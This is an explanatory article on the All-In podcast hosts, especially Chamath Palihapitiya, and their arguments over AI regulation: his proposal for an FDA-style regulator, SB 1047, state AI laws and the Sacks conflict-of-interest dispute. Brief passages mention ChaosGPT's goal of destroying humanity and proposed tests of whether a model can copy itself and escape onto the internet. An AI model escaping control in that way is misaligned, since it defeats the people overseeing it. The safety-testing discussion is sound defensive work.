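# Chamath Palihapitiya and the All-In Podcast in the AI Policy Debate

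## The podcast, its hosts and its access to Washington

*All-In* is a weekly American podcast on business, technology and politics. Its hosts are the technology investors Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Since 2023 they have argued on the show, often with each other, about whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence and who would gain from regulation. Sacks spent fourteen months as President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while continuing to host the show. Trump and several of his cabinet members have appeared as guests. Palihapitiya held no such office, but he has made some of the show's more specific proposals for regulating AI, and his views have changed.

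### The hosts and their audience

The four played poker together and began recording in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (2025), a Wall Street Journal profile by Sayre and Simonetti. Calacanis, an early investor in Uber and the trading app Robinhood, moderates. Friedberg is a former Google executive who sold a company to the agriculture firm Monsanto for $1.1 billion and now runs Ohalo, which develops agricultural technology. Sacks was the first chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace messaging company Yammer and later co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm. They call themselves "the Besties", and Calacanis once described them as "four of the most opinionated friends who've never had a boss". An episode usually opens with jokes, many of them about the hosts' money, and moves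 on to the week's markets and politics.

Palihapitiya was born in Sri Lanka in 1976, grew up in Canada and studied electrical engineering at the University of Waterloo. He joined Facebook in 2007 and later led its efforts to gain users. In 2011 he left to found Social Capital, an investment firm that backed Slack, Sacks's Yammer and the AI chip company Groq. From 2019 he sponsored a series of SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market and then merge with a private business. Four of them took Virgin Galactic, Opendoor, Clover Health and SoFi public, and the shares of all four fell steeply in 2021 and 2022. In January 2024 he announced 8090, a company that uses AI tools to rebuild business software, promising 80 percent of the features for 90 percent less money. Groq and 8090 gave him a direct financial interest in AI while he was commenting on AI policy every week.

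All-In probably has a regular audience in the hundreds of thousands, which is also how Axios described it in June 2026. Sayre and Simonetti cite the research firm Podscribe for about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views per episode in mid-2025, enough to put the show among the hundred biggest podcasts in the United States. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) gives six million downloads a month. The two figures roughly agree if the hosts release about eight episodes a month. That is plausible, because interviews come out between the weekly discussions, and in autumn 2026 the show's website listed releases two days apart. Both figures count plays, so at that rate someone who hears every episode adds about eight to the monthly total.

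### Regulatory capture at the 2023 summit

Since 2022 the hosts have also run an annual conference, the All-In Summit. About 700 people attended the first one, in Miami Beach. At the second, in Los Angeles in September 2023, Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, gave a talk that supplied much of the vocabulary for the show's later arguments about AI. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he asked the audience to yell "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" and that they did so with enthusiasm.

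Gurley's subject was regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the established firms they exist to control. He took the idea from the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry generally acquires regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. Gurley's main example was Tropos Networks, a company that his firm, Benchmark, had backed. Its wireless equipment would have let cities offer free internet access downtown, and by Gurley's account hundreds of mayors were interested. Lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast then pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected the two companies from this competition, and other states adopted similar rules.

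Gurley then applied the pattern to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for regulation in May 2023. Gurley said the leading AI companies were also spreading a negative message in Washington about open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run (the hosts usually call them "open source"). He thought the companies did this because open models were the biggest threat to their business.

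This second half of the argument is weaker than the first. In Pennsylvania there were bills and a competitor that lost out, but there was not yet an AI law to point to, and Gurley was inferring a motive from who stood to gain. Statements by OpenAI's own people give that inference mixed support. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source work, though they would still have to "comply with things". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that releasing very powerful models openly would be unwise, but conceded that competition was for the moment a more salient reason than safety for keeping them closed. Gurley also has an interest in the outcome, since venture capitalists, as Mollman points out, may profit if the startups they fund can challenge the leaders.

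Palihapitiya called for a federal AI regulator that same year, so the crowd's slogan was not a settled position among the hosts. Gurley ended by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its 2,851-mile distance from Washington, and joked that he probably couldn't get a meeting there. Eighteen months later, two of the hosts recorded outside the East Wing of the White House.

### From a fundraiser to the White House

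The hosts did not begin as Trump's allies. George Packer's profile of Sacks in The Atlantic, *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026), quotes what they said on the show after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Sacks said Trump had disqualified himself from national office, and Palihapitiya used an obscenity. Sacks moved towards the Republicans over the next few years. In 2022 he gave $1 million to a group supporting the Senate campaign of JD Vance, now the vice president.

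On June 6, 2024, Sacks and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco that raised $12 million. A week earlier, Sacks had said on the podcast that other technology investors already favored Trump in private, and that a public event would "break the ice" and start a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Two weeks after the fundraiser, Trump was a guest on *All-In*. Sacks later said he had never expected to go into government until Trump came on the show (Goldman, 2025, *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*).

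On December 5, 2024, Trump announced that Sacks would be the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and would also lead the president's council of science and technology advisers, as Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) reported. The job was part-time and unpaid, and Sacks took it on the condition that he could stay at Craft Ventures. He served as a "special government employee", a status for outside experts that needs no Senate confirmation and allows up to 130 days of work a year. He was czar from January 20, 2025 to March 26, 2026. He remains co-chair of the science council, and Friedberg is now a member too. In September 2026, CBS News still called Sacks a top Trump adviser on AI.

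With Sacks in office, the other hosts gained access that few journalists have. In March 2025 Palihapitiya and Friedberg toured the White House and interviewed the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Friedberg told listeners that the day was one of the best of his life. Within days they interviewed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for nearly two hours, and two months later they interviewed the secretaries of agriculture and the interior. That September the show posted a video of Trump giving a private tour of the Oval Office.

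### The "Winning the AI Race" event

The podcast came closest to an official role on July 23, 2025, when it co-hosted the event at which Trump presented his AI policy. Sacks had wanted *All-In* to be the only host. The Times saw a proposal in which the show asked sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events at a summit with the president. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worried that the event would look like a government endorsement of the podcast and called for a second host. Sacks brought in the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors. Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the event. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that no VIP reception took place and that the podcast lost money on the event.

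Goldman, who covered the day for Fortune, describes it as a live podcast in an auditorium near the White House, with patriotic music and an audience of several hundred. Sacks opened it and then left most of the hosting to his colleagues and the forum's founders. Their guests included Vance, who warned against regulating the industry "to death", and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, also spoke. Calacanis described some less friendly exchanges on his own podcast two days later, in *Behind the scenes at the ALL-IN AI SUMMIT* (2025). He said he had debated immigration with Vance and criticized the energy secretary for dismissing solar power.

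The policy itself was the AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations. Trump had ordered it after revoking the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. Sacks described three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure in the United States, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. In practice that meant:

- loosening federal and state rules that the administration thought were holding AI back
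- building more data centers, and more power supply to run them
- exporting American AI technology to approved countries while limiting China's access
- making sure that the language models the government uses are free of what the administration regards as ideological bias

Trump gave the closing speech, which lasted nearly an hour. He signed executive orders, including ones to speed up data center construction and promote exports of AI systems, and handed Sacks the pen.

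Palihapitiya was one of the hosts who walked through the plan on stage and questioned the guests. Goldman credits Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, with writing the plan.

### The dispute over Sacks's investments

Four months later, on November 30, 2025, the Times published its investigation of Sacks. Five reporters reviewed his financial disclosures and concluded that he had positioned himself to benefit personally from policies he was shaping. They counted 708 technology investments, held directly or through Craft, of which at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. His ethics paperwork listed only 11 of those as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although the companies advertised AI products or services and 41 had "AI" in their names.

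Two ethics waivers from March 2025 allowed Sacks to work on matters in which he had a financial interest. The White House wrote in them that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency positions and were selling stakes in Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI. It claimed that what remained was too small to influence him. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, rejected this reasoning in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story. She called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance.

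Sacks denied all of it. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) reports that he called the article a "nothing burger" on X and said that the reporters made a new accusation each time he disproved the last one. His defamation law firm, Clare Locke, wrote to the Times that he had taken every step the Office of Government Ethics required. On *All-In*, Sacks said that selling his holdings had cost him so much that he lost money by taking the job. Hoffman said that the ethics office had told Sacks to sell some types of AI investment and keep others. The Times stood by its reporting.

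Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI company. The Times went by how companies marketed themselves, and by late 2025 many software startups were marketing AI. The White House used a narrower test, whether AI was already material to the core business, but it added that many of the companies would probably use AI in future, which somewhat weakens the case for leaving them out. The count also doesn't show how much the stakes were worth. Sacks's public filings leave out the value of the stakes he kept and when he sold the others, so outsiders can't use them to check whether he gained from the job, as his critics suspect, or lost by it, as he says.

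One of the paper's more specific examples is BitGo, a company that provides services to issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a constant price of one dollar. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, a stake that would be worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. Sacks backed the law that regulates stablecoins. BitGo advertised its services as a fit for the new rules and filed to sell shares to the public two months after the law passed. Hoffman replied that the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. Even if that is true, an investor in one firm can profit from a law that helps its whole industry.

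The podcast also made money from Sacks's position. The Times estimated ticket sales for the 2025 summit at $21 million, up from $15 million the year before. Sacks gave up his share of revenue related to AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but could still share in revenue from tickets and the show's $1,200-a-bottle tequila.

### Access and influence

It is fairly clear that Sacks changed American AI policy. He co-wrote the Action Plan and argued inside the White House for letting Nvidia sell more chips abroad. In July 2025 he and Huang made that case to Trump in the Oval Office, and the Times reports that Trump cleared sales to China before the meeting ended. Sacks did not always get his way immediately. According to NPR, the administration shelved his idea of an order against state AI laws several times before Trump signed one in December 2025. But he did all of this as an official with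 direct access to the president, which he would have had without the podcast.

Basu (2026) makes the best case for the podcast as an influence in its own right in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, a September Axios article. Basu argues that the show's network of investors now supplies the White House with both ideas and people. The supply of people is easy to document, since half of the regular hosts sit on the science council and Brad Gerstner, a frequent stand-in host, helped conceive Trump Accounts, a program outside AI policy. During a live interview at the 2026 summit, Huang paused to take a call from Trump, who told the cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

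Basu's main example of the podcast's ideas influencing policy concerns a plan for the government to review the most capable AI models for 90 days before release. Trump weakened the plan in mid-2026 after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was too long. The timing is consistent with the podcast having had an influence, but several people were making the same argument to a president who already wanted less regulation, and Sacks could speak to him directly. Asked about the podcast's circle, White House spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open communication with technology leaders had helped the country's lead. Neither Basu nor the Times identifies an official who adopted a policy after hearing it on the show.

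The show may have had its clearest effect earlier, when it brought Sacks and Trump together. By Sacks's account, the June 2024 interview made a government job seem possible. But the $12 million fundraiser mattered at least as much, and Sacks might have reached Trump through it without a podcast.

The evidence is weaker for Palihapitiya. Introducing its own interview with him in June 2026, Axios wrote that his opinions "carry weight in The White House", but it gave no example of a decision he had affected. Three months later, Basu listed him among the names circulating for a new post of AI czar, which went to Jay Clayton.

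## Palihapitiya's 2023 proposal for a federal AI regulator

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Palihapitiya used a Twitter post to call for a federal body to oversee AI. He wrote that companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, and that aviation and securities have their own regulators. He thought AI would need one too, and that the FDA's approval process was the most credible one to adapt. The FDA comparison returned to the debate in 2026. The post had passed 1.2 million views when Calacanis read it out on episode 124 of *All-In*, released on April 14. When Calacanis asked whether he really wanted developers to submit their tools to the government for approval, Palihapitiya said he did.

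The hosts had been discussing Auto-GPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model to break the goal into steps and carry them out online with little supervision. Somebody had already made a version called ChaosGPT and given it the goal of destroying humanity. Sacks called it "kind of a joke". Palihapitiya worried about what a more serious user could do. He said that someone who knew of an unpatched flaw in Windows could tell an agent to exploit it and bring down a plane, without the technical skill that hackers used to need. Earlier in the episode he had described agents as "ruthless" in pursuing a goal and said they would take decades to replace good human judgment.

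### How the agency would work

Palihapitiya wanted a new agency because he expected that, without one, AI would repeat the history of Section 230, the part of a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress wrote it before social media existed and had not managed to update it, so in early 2023 the Supreme Court was considering how it applied to the algorithms that recommend videos. The Court decided that case in May without settling the question. Palihapitiya expected existing agencies to stretch old laws to cover AI and the disputes to reach the Supreme Court, whose justices he considered the last people who should decide them. "There is no world in which this will be unregulated," he said, so he saw the choice as one between a specialist agency and a brittle law.

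This argument gives more reason to want an agency than to expect one, because only Congress could create a regulator with the FDA's powers, and Palihapitiya's complaint was that Congress could not pass a new framework.

Palihapitiya liked two things about the FDA. The president appoints its commissioner, but the agency works at arm's length and hires experts in the products it reviews. It also has several routes to approval, from emergency authorizations that take days to drug trials that take years. An AI agency with the same range could clear a simple product quickly and spend longer on a dangerous one.

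Under his scheme, a developer could build any model or agent, just as a chemist may make any compound. Before the developer released it, the agency's experts would run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and watch what it did. If they were satisfied, it could run on the open internet. Most developers rent their computing power from firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Palihapitiya expected the government to make every provider of GPUs, the chips that AI models run on, enforce these checks.

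As a precedent, he cited his time at Facebook, where he had run the platform on which outside developers built apps. He said developers submitted code, and his team ran it in a sandbox, worked out what it was designed to do and told them whether it could go live. Apple and Google review apps for their stores in a similar way.

The precedent shows that a host can check software before letting it run, but it is less helpful for predicting what reviewers would learn about a general-purpose model. A reviewer can see most of what a photo app does by using it for an afternoon, but what an agent does depends on the goal a user gives it. Auto-GPT could be harmless in every test and still do damage when a later user typed in a malicious request.

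### Friedberg on software that can run anywhere

Friedberg thought it was nearly impossible to regulate what software people write. Developers could run it in any country, he argued, and if the United States restricted them, they would work elsewhere and take the economic benefit with them. He preferred to prohibit harmful acts. Breaking into someone's computer was already a crime, whatever tool the intruder used, and no one proposed regulating Microsoft Word even though people could forge letters with it.

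Palihapitiya replied that an agent like Auto-GPT has to contact other services over the internet and somebody usually hosts it. He was content to let people do what they wanted on their own machines. If someone ran an unapproved agent from abroad (his example was Tajikistan), he said, American networks could block traffic from addresses there.

Friedberg answered that a criminal wouldn't rent servers from Amazon but would set up his own and disguise where they were. The government, he said, would have to monitor the whole internet and put firewalls across it to stop him. Calacanis drew an analogy to cars, which people may build without brakes for use on their own land but must bring up to federal safety standards before driving on public roads. But the police can see a car on a public road, and Friedberg's point was that they might never find the server.

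Palihapitiya had no good answer to this. His scheme would have worked reasonably well on startups and hobbyists, who rent computing openly and want to keep their accounts. But he said he feared anarchists and others who wanted to cause chaos, and they had the strongest reason to avoid any host that checked.

Friedberg overstated how easy this would be in 2023. He pointed out that GPT-4 was small enough to store on a hard drive and run on any set of servers. But OpenAI had not released the weights, and Altman wrote in testimony a month later, published in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), that only OpenAI and Microsoft had copies of OpenAI's most powerful models. Anyone using GPT-4 had to go through one of those two companies. The objection was serious for open models, which were weaker at the time, and it would become more serious as they improved.

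Friedberg also doubted that more than 180 countries would ever regulate AI together. Palihapitiya didn't think they had to. Europe, Canada, Japan and China each have their own drug regulator, and their rules overlap a lot. He expected the same for AI. Separate regulators would remove the need for a global agency, but a country with looser rules could still move ahead of the United States, which worried Friedberg most.

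### Sacks on testing and permissionless innovation

Sacks accepted that AI might one day need regulation, but he objected mainly that nobody yet knew what to test for. Drug regulators have the double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug, and AI had no equivalent. He said a friend had used Auto-GPT to book a wine tasting. A reviewer might find the tool harmless in 99.9 percent of cases and still imagine a few bad ones, and Sacks asked how the agency was supposed to decide.

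Palihapitiya called the idea that AI could not be tested "laughable". He said drug approval was less standardized than Sacks made it sound, because each company negotiates with the FDA over what its trial should measure and what counts as success. He was confident that if the teams at OpenAI and its rival DeepMind had to agree on whether a model was good, they would find a systematic way to test it. He also suggested running an agent in two sealed-off copies of the internet in parallel, and guessed that reviewers could reach a verdict in weeks.

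He was right that testing was possible. According to Altman's testimony, OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had tested whether it could carry out certain actions autonomously. But six months is much longer than weeks, and a company can run tests without saying what result should keep a product off the market. Palihapitiya described a way to set a standard but left the standard itself to others, namely OpenAI and DeepMind. That also weakened his case, because a test written by the two leading labs is close to what Sacks feared.

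Sacks's second objection was that if developers had to go to Washington for approval, big donors and the politically connected would get it, while the next Mark Zuckerberg, working in a dorm room, wouldn't know how to compete. He credited the past 25 years of progress in software to "permissionless innovation", meaning that a college dropout can start a project without asking anyone. He contrasted this with the drug industry, where he said a new company has to raise hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody starts out with two people in a garage.

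Palihapitiya had a reasonable reply on cost. He said biotech researchers also work without permission until they want to sell a product. Drug development is expensive, he argued, because companies have to test compounds on large and varied groups of people, whereas an AI agency would only have to run software. He admitted his plan would cause some friction for small developers but thought AI's worst possible outcomes were bad enough to justify it.

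Palihapitiya did not reply to the charge of favoritism. A cheap, fast review would make favoritism less likely, because a small developer could afford to go through it without lobbyists. But officials would still have discretion over which route a product took and what its developer had to prove, and the flexibility he admired in the FDA increases that discretion.

They also disagreed about timing. Sacks thought the others were overstating AI's power, and wanted to see how the industry's own safeguards developed first. Palihapitiya said that people are bad at understanding compound growth. He argued that six months of AI progress was like ten to twelve years in other technologies, with something new appearing every day or two. He gave no measurement to support that ratio. Sacks agreed that the pace was very fast but thought it made regulation harder, because a new agency would have no idea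 how to judge the technology it was reviewing.

### Calacanis on self-regulation

Calacanis, to his own surprise, argued Palihapitiya's case. He described an agent that would build fake bank websites, email links to them, learn which emails worked and empty people's accounts on a scale that no room full of hackers could match. When Sacks objected that such capabilities did not exist, Calacanis cited a post from five minutes earlier, in which a developer showed an agent building a website with user logins and putting it online. Sacks said that was far from bringing down the banking system.

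Calacanis worried about the same dangers as Palihapitiya but wanted AI companies to regulate themselves quickly, so that the government wouldn't have to. He said an industry could either wait for an outside regulator, as drug companies and carmakers had, or set its own rules, as Hollywood did with film ratings. Sacks also supported self-regulation, though he thought the danger was still mostly speculative.

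Sacks pointed out that OpenAI already had a team looking for misuse, though he distrusted such teams on questions of censorship. He also expected the police to get better tools. He said early critics had dismissed Bitcoin as a currency for criminals, but companies such as Chainalysis later learned to trace transactions and helped prosecutors catch criminals who used it.

Someone, probably Palihapitiya, asked Sacks whether he was willing to hand OpenAI a responsibility to society. The question was fair, but in April 2023 there was a practical case for relying on the company. Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT reached GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could cut off a dangerous user before a new agency could hire its staff. That would no longer work once people could download a similarly capable model and run it themselves. Palihapitiya's hosting rules would also have worked poorly in that case.

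### The opinion piece

Palihapitiya also made his case in an opinion piece for the technology news site The Information, titled *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. It almost certainly came out by early May 2023, because The Information held a subscriber call on AI regulation in the first days of that month and, in its account of the call, introduced him as someone who had already written about AI for its opinion section.

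He opened the proposal with economic history, though on the podcast he had mostly talked about disasters. He wrote that people in technology tend to see regulation as an obstacle to innovation, but that transparent and expert oversight had helped economies grow. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and added that this held even where governments had introduced it late or done it badly at first.

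If late regulation has usually worked out, that history gives some support to Sacks, who wanted to wait. Palihapitiya's argument for acting immediately therefore depended on his podcast claim that AI was moving too fast, and the first serious accident would do too much harm, for the usual trial and error.

### Altman's testimony and episode 129

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee for something close to what Palihapitiya had proposed. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) lists his three main requests:

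- a new agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability
- tests that potentially dangerous models would have to pass before release
- independent audits

The agency could also revoke a license, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In a transcript reposted by HygoNews, Altman gave the example of testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. The auditors would be experts independent of both the company and the agency.

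Altman's version dealt with two of the problems Sacks had raised in April. It named at least one thing to test for, and its capability threshold meant that a student with a small project would not need a license. Palihapitiya had offered faster routes to approval but had not said any project would be exempt. He was more specific than Altman about enforcement, explaining how hosting companies would keep unapproved software from running.

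Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of AI companies, also brought up the FDA at the hearing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he proposed requiring developers to make a safety case and prove that a program's benefits outweighed its harms. Altman cited the United Nations' nuclear agency instead. The Associated Press (2023) reported that he and Marcus wanted an international regulator if possible, whereas Palihapitiya had asked for a domestic one. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

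Three days later the hosts discussed the hearing on episode 129, "Sam Altman plays chess with regulators". The running order published by All-In (2023) lists a segment on the "regulatory capture angle". A machine-generated summary of the episode, *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* (2023), quotes Sacks as saying Altman "just went straight for the end game", meaning regulatory capture. This fits Sacks's argument in April that an approval process would most benefit the well connected.

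The hearing itself offered some support for the accusation. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman to send him the details of his proposed standards, inviting the head of the leading AI company to help draft the rules for its competitors, and Altman agreed. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

But Marcus and Palihapitiya also wanted a new regulator, and neither had an AI lab to protect. Palihapitiya had proposed his agency a month before Altman testified. IBM, a much older company than OpenAI, argued for something narrower than a new regulator. A licensing agency could still have ended up serving OpenAI, whatever the motives of those who asked for it, so the accusation is stronger as a prediction about the agency than as an explanation of why Altman wanted it.

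Friedberg again argued that enforcement would be difficult. He expected models to move onto people's own devices and to change every day, and said that regulators would have no easy way to approve them all, certainly not "in 5 or 10 years". In November 2025, *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* (2025), a page that grades the episode's predictions, judged it too early to tell whether he was right. Apple, for instance, was running a small model on its phones but sending harder requests to larger models in data centers, where a scheme like Palihapitiya's could still regulate them.

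The evidence for Palihapitiya's own position that day is weaker. The machine-made summary describes him as "supporting thoughtful oversight" while Sacks opposed it, but it doesn't quote him on the subject, and such summaries can mix up speakers. He probably still favored a regulator, since the description matches what he had said in April and written since. The summary doesn't show whether he endorsed Altman's licensing plan.

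Altman later moved away from licensing. When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he joined executives from Microsoft, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave in urging a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift. If he had wanted licensing to shut out competitors, he had either given up on it or found that the new administration, which opposed such rules, would not offer it.

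## State AI laws and federal review of new models, 2024 to May 2026

In November 2023, Palihapitiya still wanted an FDA-style review for AI. By mid-2025, he was telling listeners to worry more about overregulation than about the technology. He doesn't seem to have explained the change on air, so its timing is only roughly known.

### Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed a 111-page executive order on AI. Companies training the largest models had to notify the government and share their safety test results, but they did not have to wait for approval. The All-In hosts discussed the order that week in *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI* (2023).

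Friedberg objected that the order regulated "systems and methods" and repeated his view that the law should punish harmful acts instead. He thought rules based on a model's size would look medieval within three years. Sacks said the order treated AI as guilty of a "pre crime". He predicted that dozens of agencies would write overlapping rules until companies begged for a single regulator, and that the country would end up with a "federal software commission".

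Palihapitiya agreed that the order was incoherent. He had met Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, early in the process, and thought too many people with access to the drafters had since made their own additions. He still said the FDA was probably the best model, and complained that the order left out the sandbox testing he had proposed.

His proposal had narrowed since April, when he wanted reviewers to test models and agents in general before release. He now said that most AI was just software and that only "some very specific kinds of businesses" needed a test. He thought these businesses would be easy to define, but he didn't define them. His position was now closer to that of Sacks, who saw no clear line between AI and other software, though Sacks would have opposed even a small approval scheme.

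### The Altman interview and SB 1047

Altman still favored a regulator in May 2024. In All-In's *In conversation with Sam Altman*, he proposed an international agency to test the most powerful systems for abilities such as improving themselves or designing a bioweapon. When a host raised Gurley's argument about regulatory capture, Altman said he would be content to cover only models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, which would spare startups. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he expected anything written into law to be wrong within twelve months. Palihapitiya had made much the same argument a year earlier when he warned against a brittle law.

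One of the hosts, whom the transcript doesn't identify, complained that a California bill would let the government audit a model's code and weights and would require developers to get its "checkmark" before release. Altman answered that regulators certify an airplane by testing it and don't need to read all of its code. His answer was close to Palihapitiya's sandbox, but in his recap after Altman left, Palihapitiya talked about which companies would make money from AI and did not mention regulation.

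The California bill was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and hire outside auditors to check compliance
- be able to shut the model down
- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure

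The state attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The host's description was wrong on the main point, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and no official had to approve a release.

Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 and the bill in February 2024, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*. The state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, less than two weeks after the Altman interview. In *California's Senate Bill 1047*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Midha and Harris (2024) told technology companies that the bill was only "the tip of the iceberg", with more than 600 AI bills pending nationwide. Wiener told Lawfare that he had made significant changes for critics who engaged with him, but that others wanted no regulation of AI.

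Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, argued for it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that software companies had wrongly concluded from Section 230 that nobody could sue them, and that ordinary law has no exemption for harm done by a computer. If Calvin was right, developers could already be sued for carelessness, and the bill mainly spelled out what being careful required. Opponents could use the same point to argue that the bill was unnecessary, as Friedberg later did with other state laws.

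Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of whether anyone was using them for something dangerous, and said smaller models could do as much harm. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto on Lawfare's podcast the following week.

### Palihapitiya on "autocomplete"

The earliest clear sign of Palihapitiya's new position is in *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an All-In episode from around the start of June 2025. The House of Representatives had just passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent.

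When Calacanis asked about job losses, Palihapitiya said he would ignore the question and remarked that Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments". He called this a smart strategy. He said Google and Meta could pay for AI out of their other businesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI had to find an angle that would attract investors. He added that Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares in these funding rounds, so they profited from their worldview and would spread it more aggressively. Later he asked whether people should fear government overregulation or "autocomplete", and said they should not be so afraid of the latter yet. He acknowledged that it might one day become as capable as a person.

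Palihapitiya's fundraising argument is weak without a comparison between Anthropic's warnings near funding rounds and those at other times. Anthropic often raised money and often warned about AI, so some warnings would fall near a funding round by chance. Palihapitiya also gave no dates. Sacks, who was harsher about Anthropic's politics, thought its people always believed the warnings and perhaps timed the press releases.

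The "autocomplete" description also seems inconsistent with the fear Palihapitiya expressed in April 2023 that an agent built on GPT-4 could help someone bring down a plane. The models of 2025 were much more capable. If he had decided that his earlier fears were exaggerated, he didn't say why. In the meantime, he had started an AI software company, raised money for Trump and seen a co-host become the president's AI adviser. Any of these could have influenced him, but there is no direct evidence that any did.

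In the same episode, Sacks made the more political argument that Anthropic, former Biden officials and donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, wanted global control over computing power. He accepted that AI might escape human control but thought China was more likely to win the AI race, and put the chance of that at perhaps 30 percent. His biggest worry about AI was that a government would use it to control its citizens.

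### The case for one federal rulebook

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. On September 29, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The hosts discussed both events a few days later in the All-In episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*.

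Palihapitiya called the state laws "really, really dumb". He expected that 50 sets of rules, some conservative and some progressive, would leave the industry unable to raise productivity and economic growth. He doubted that anyone in a state capital could write rules as good as the federal government's or Sacks's. He wanted a complete moratorium on state laws while the federal government worked out a single framework.

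His main evidence was the car market. California sets its own emissions standards, and he said that having two sets of rules had caused most carmakers to break even or lose money. This overstates the damage, since General Motors alone earned about $10 billion in 2023. The example also supports a milder policy than a moratorium. Federal law generally bars states from setting emissions standards for new cars but makes an exception for California, whose standards other states may copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and California can still try stricter ones.

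Calacanis defended that arrangement. He said California's standards had removed 70 percent of the state's pollution and led the world, and that Americans benefit from being able to choose a state whose laws suit them. But he disliked the AI laws he had seen and said he was torn. He ended the episode by asking listeners to email him a single example of harm from AI that existing law did not cover.

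Friedberg also wanted Congress to override the states. He again preferred punishing harm to inspecting systems, and thought existing criminal and civil law covered most of the harm legislators feared.

Sacks relied more on ideology and the Constitution. He counted more than a thousand AI bills in state legislatures that year and 118 laws already passed. He mainly criticized Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination". He said the state could prosecute both a lender and the developer of its AI model if the model used only neutral criteria such as credit ratings but still turned down more applicants from a protected group. He expected developers to respond by building progressive values into their models. The law was less strict than this suggests, because it required reasonable care to prevent discrimination and did not make every unequal result an offense. Sacks also argued that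 the Constitution's commerce clause exists to create one national market, which had helped American internet companies outgrow European ones.

His argument was weaker when he called state reporting rules a "trap for startups". SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models, and few startups can afford to train one. If all fifty states passed similar laws, they would mostly burden companies that can afford lawyers, although a state could pass a broader law.

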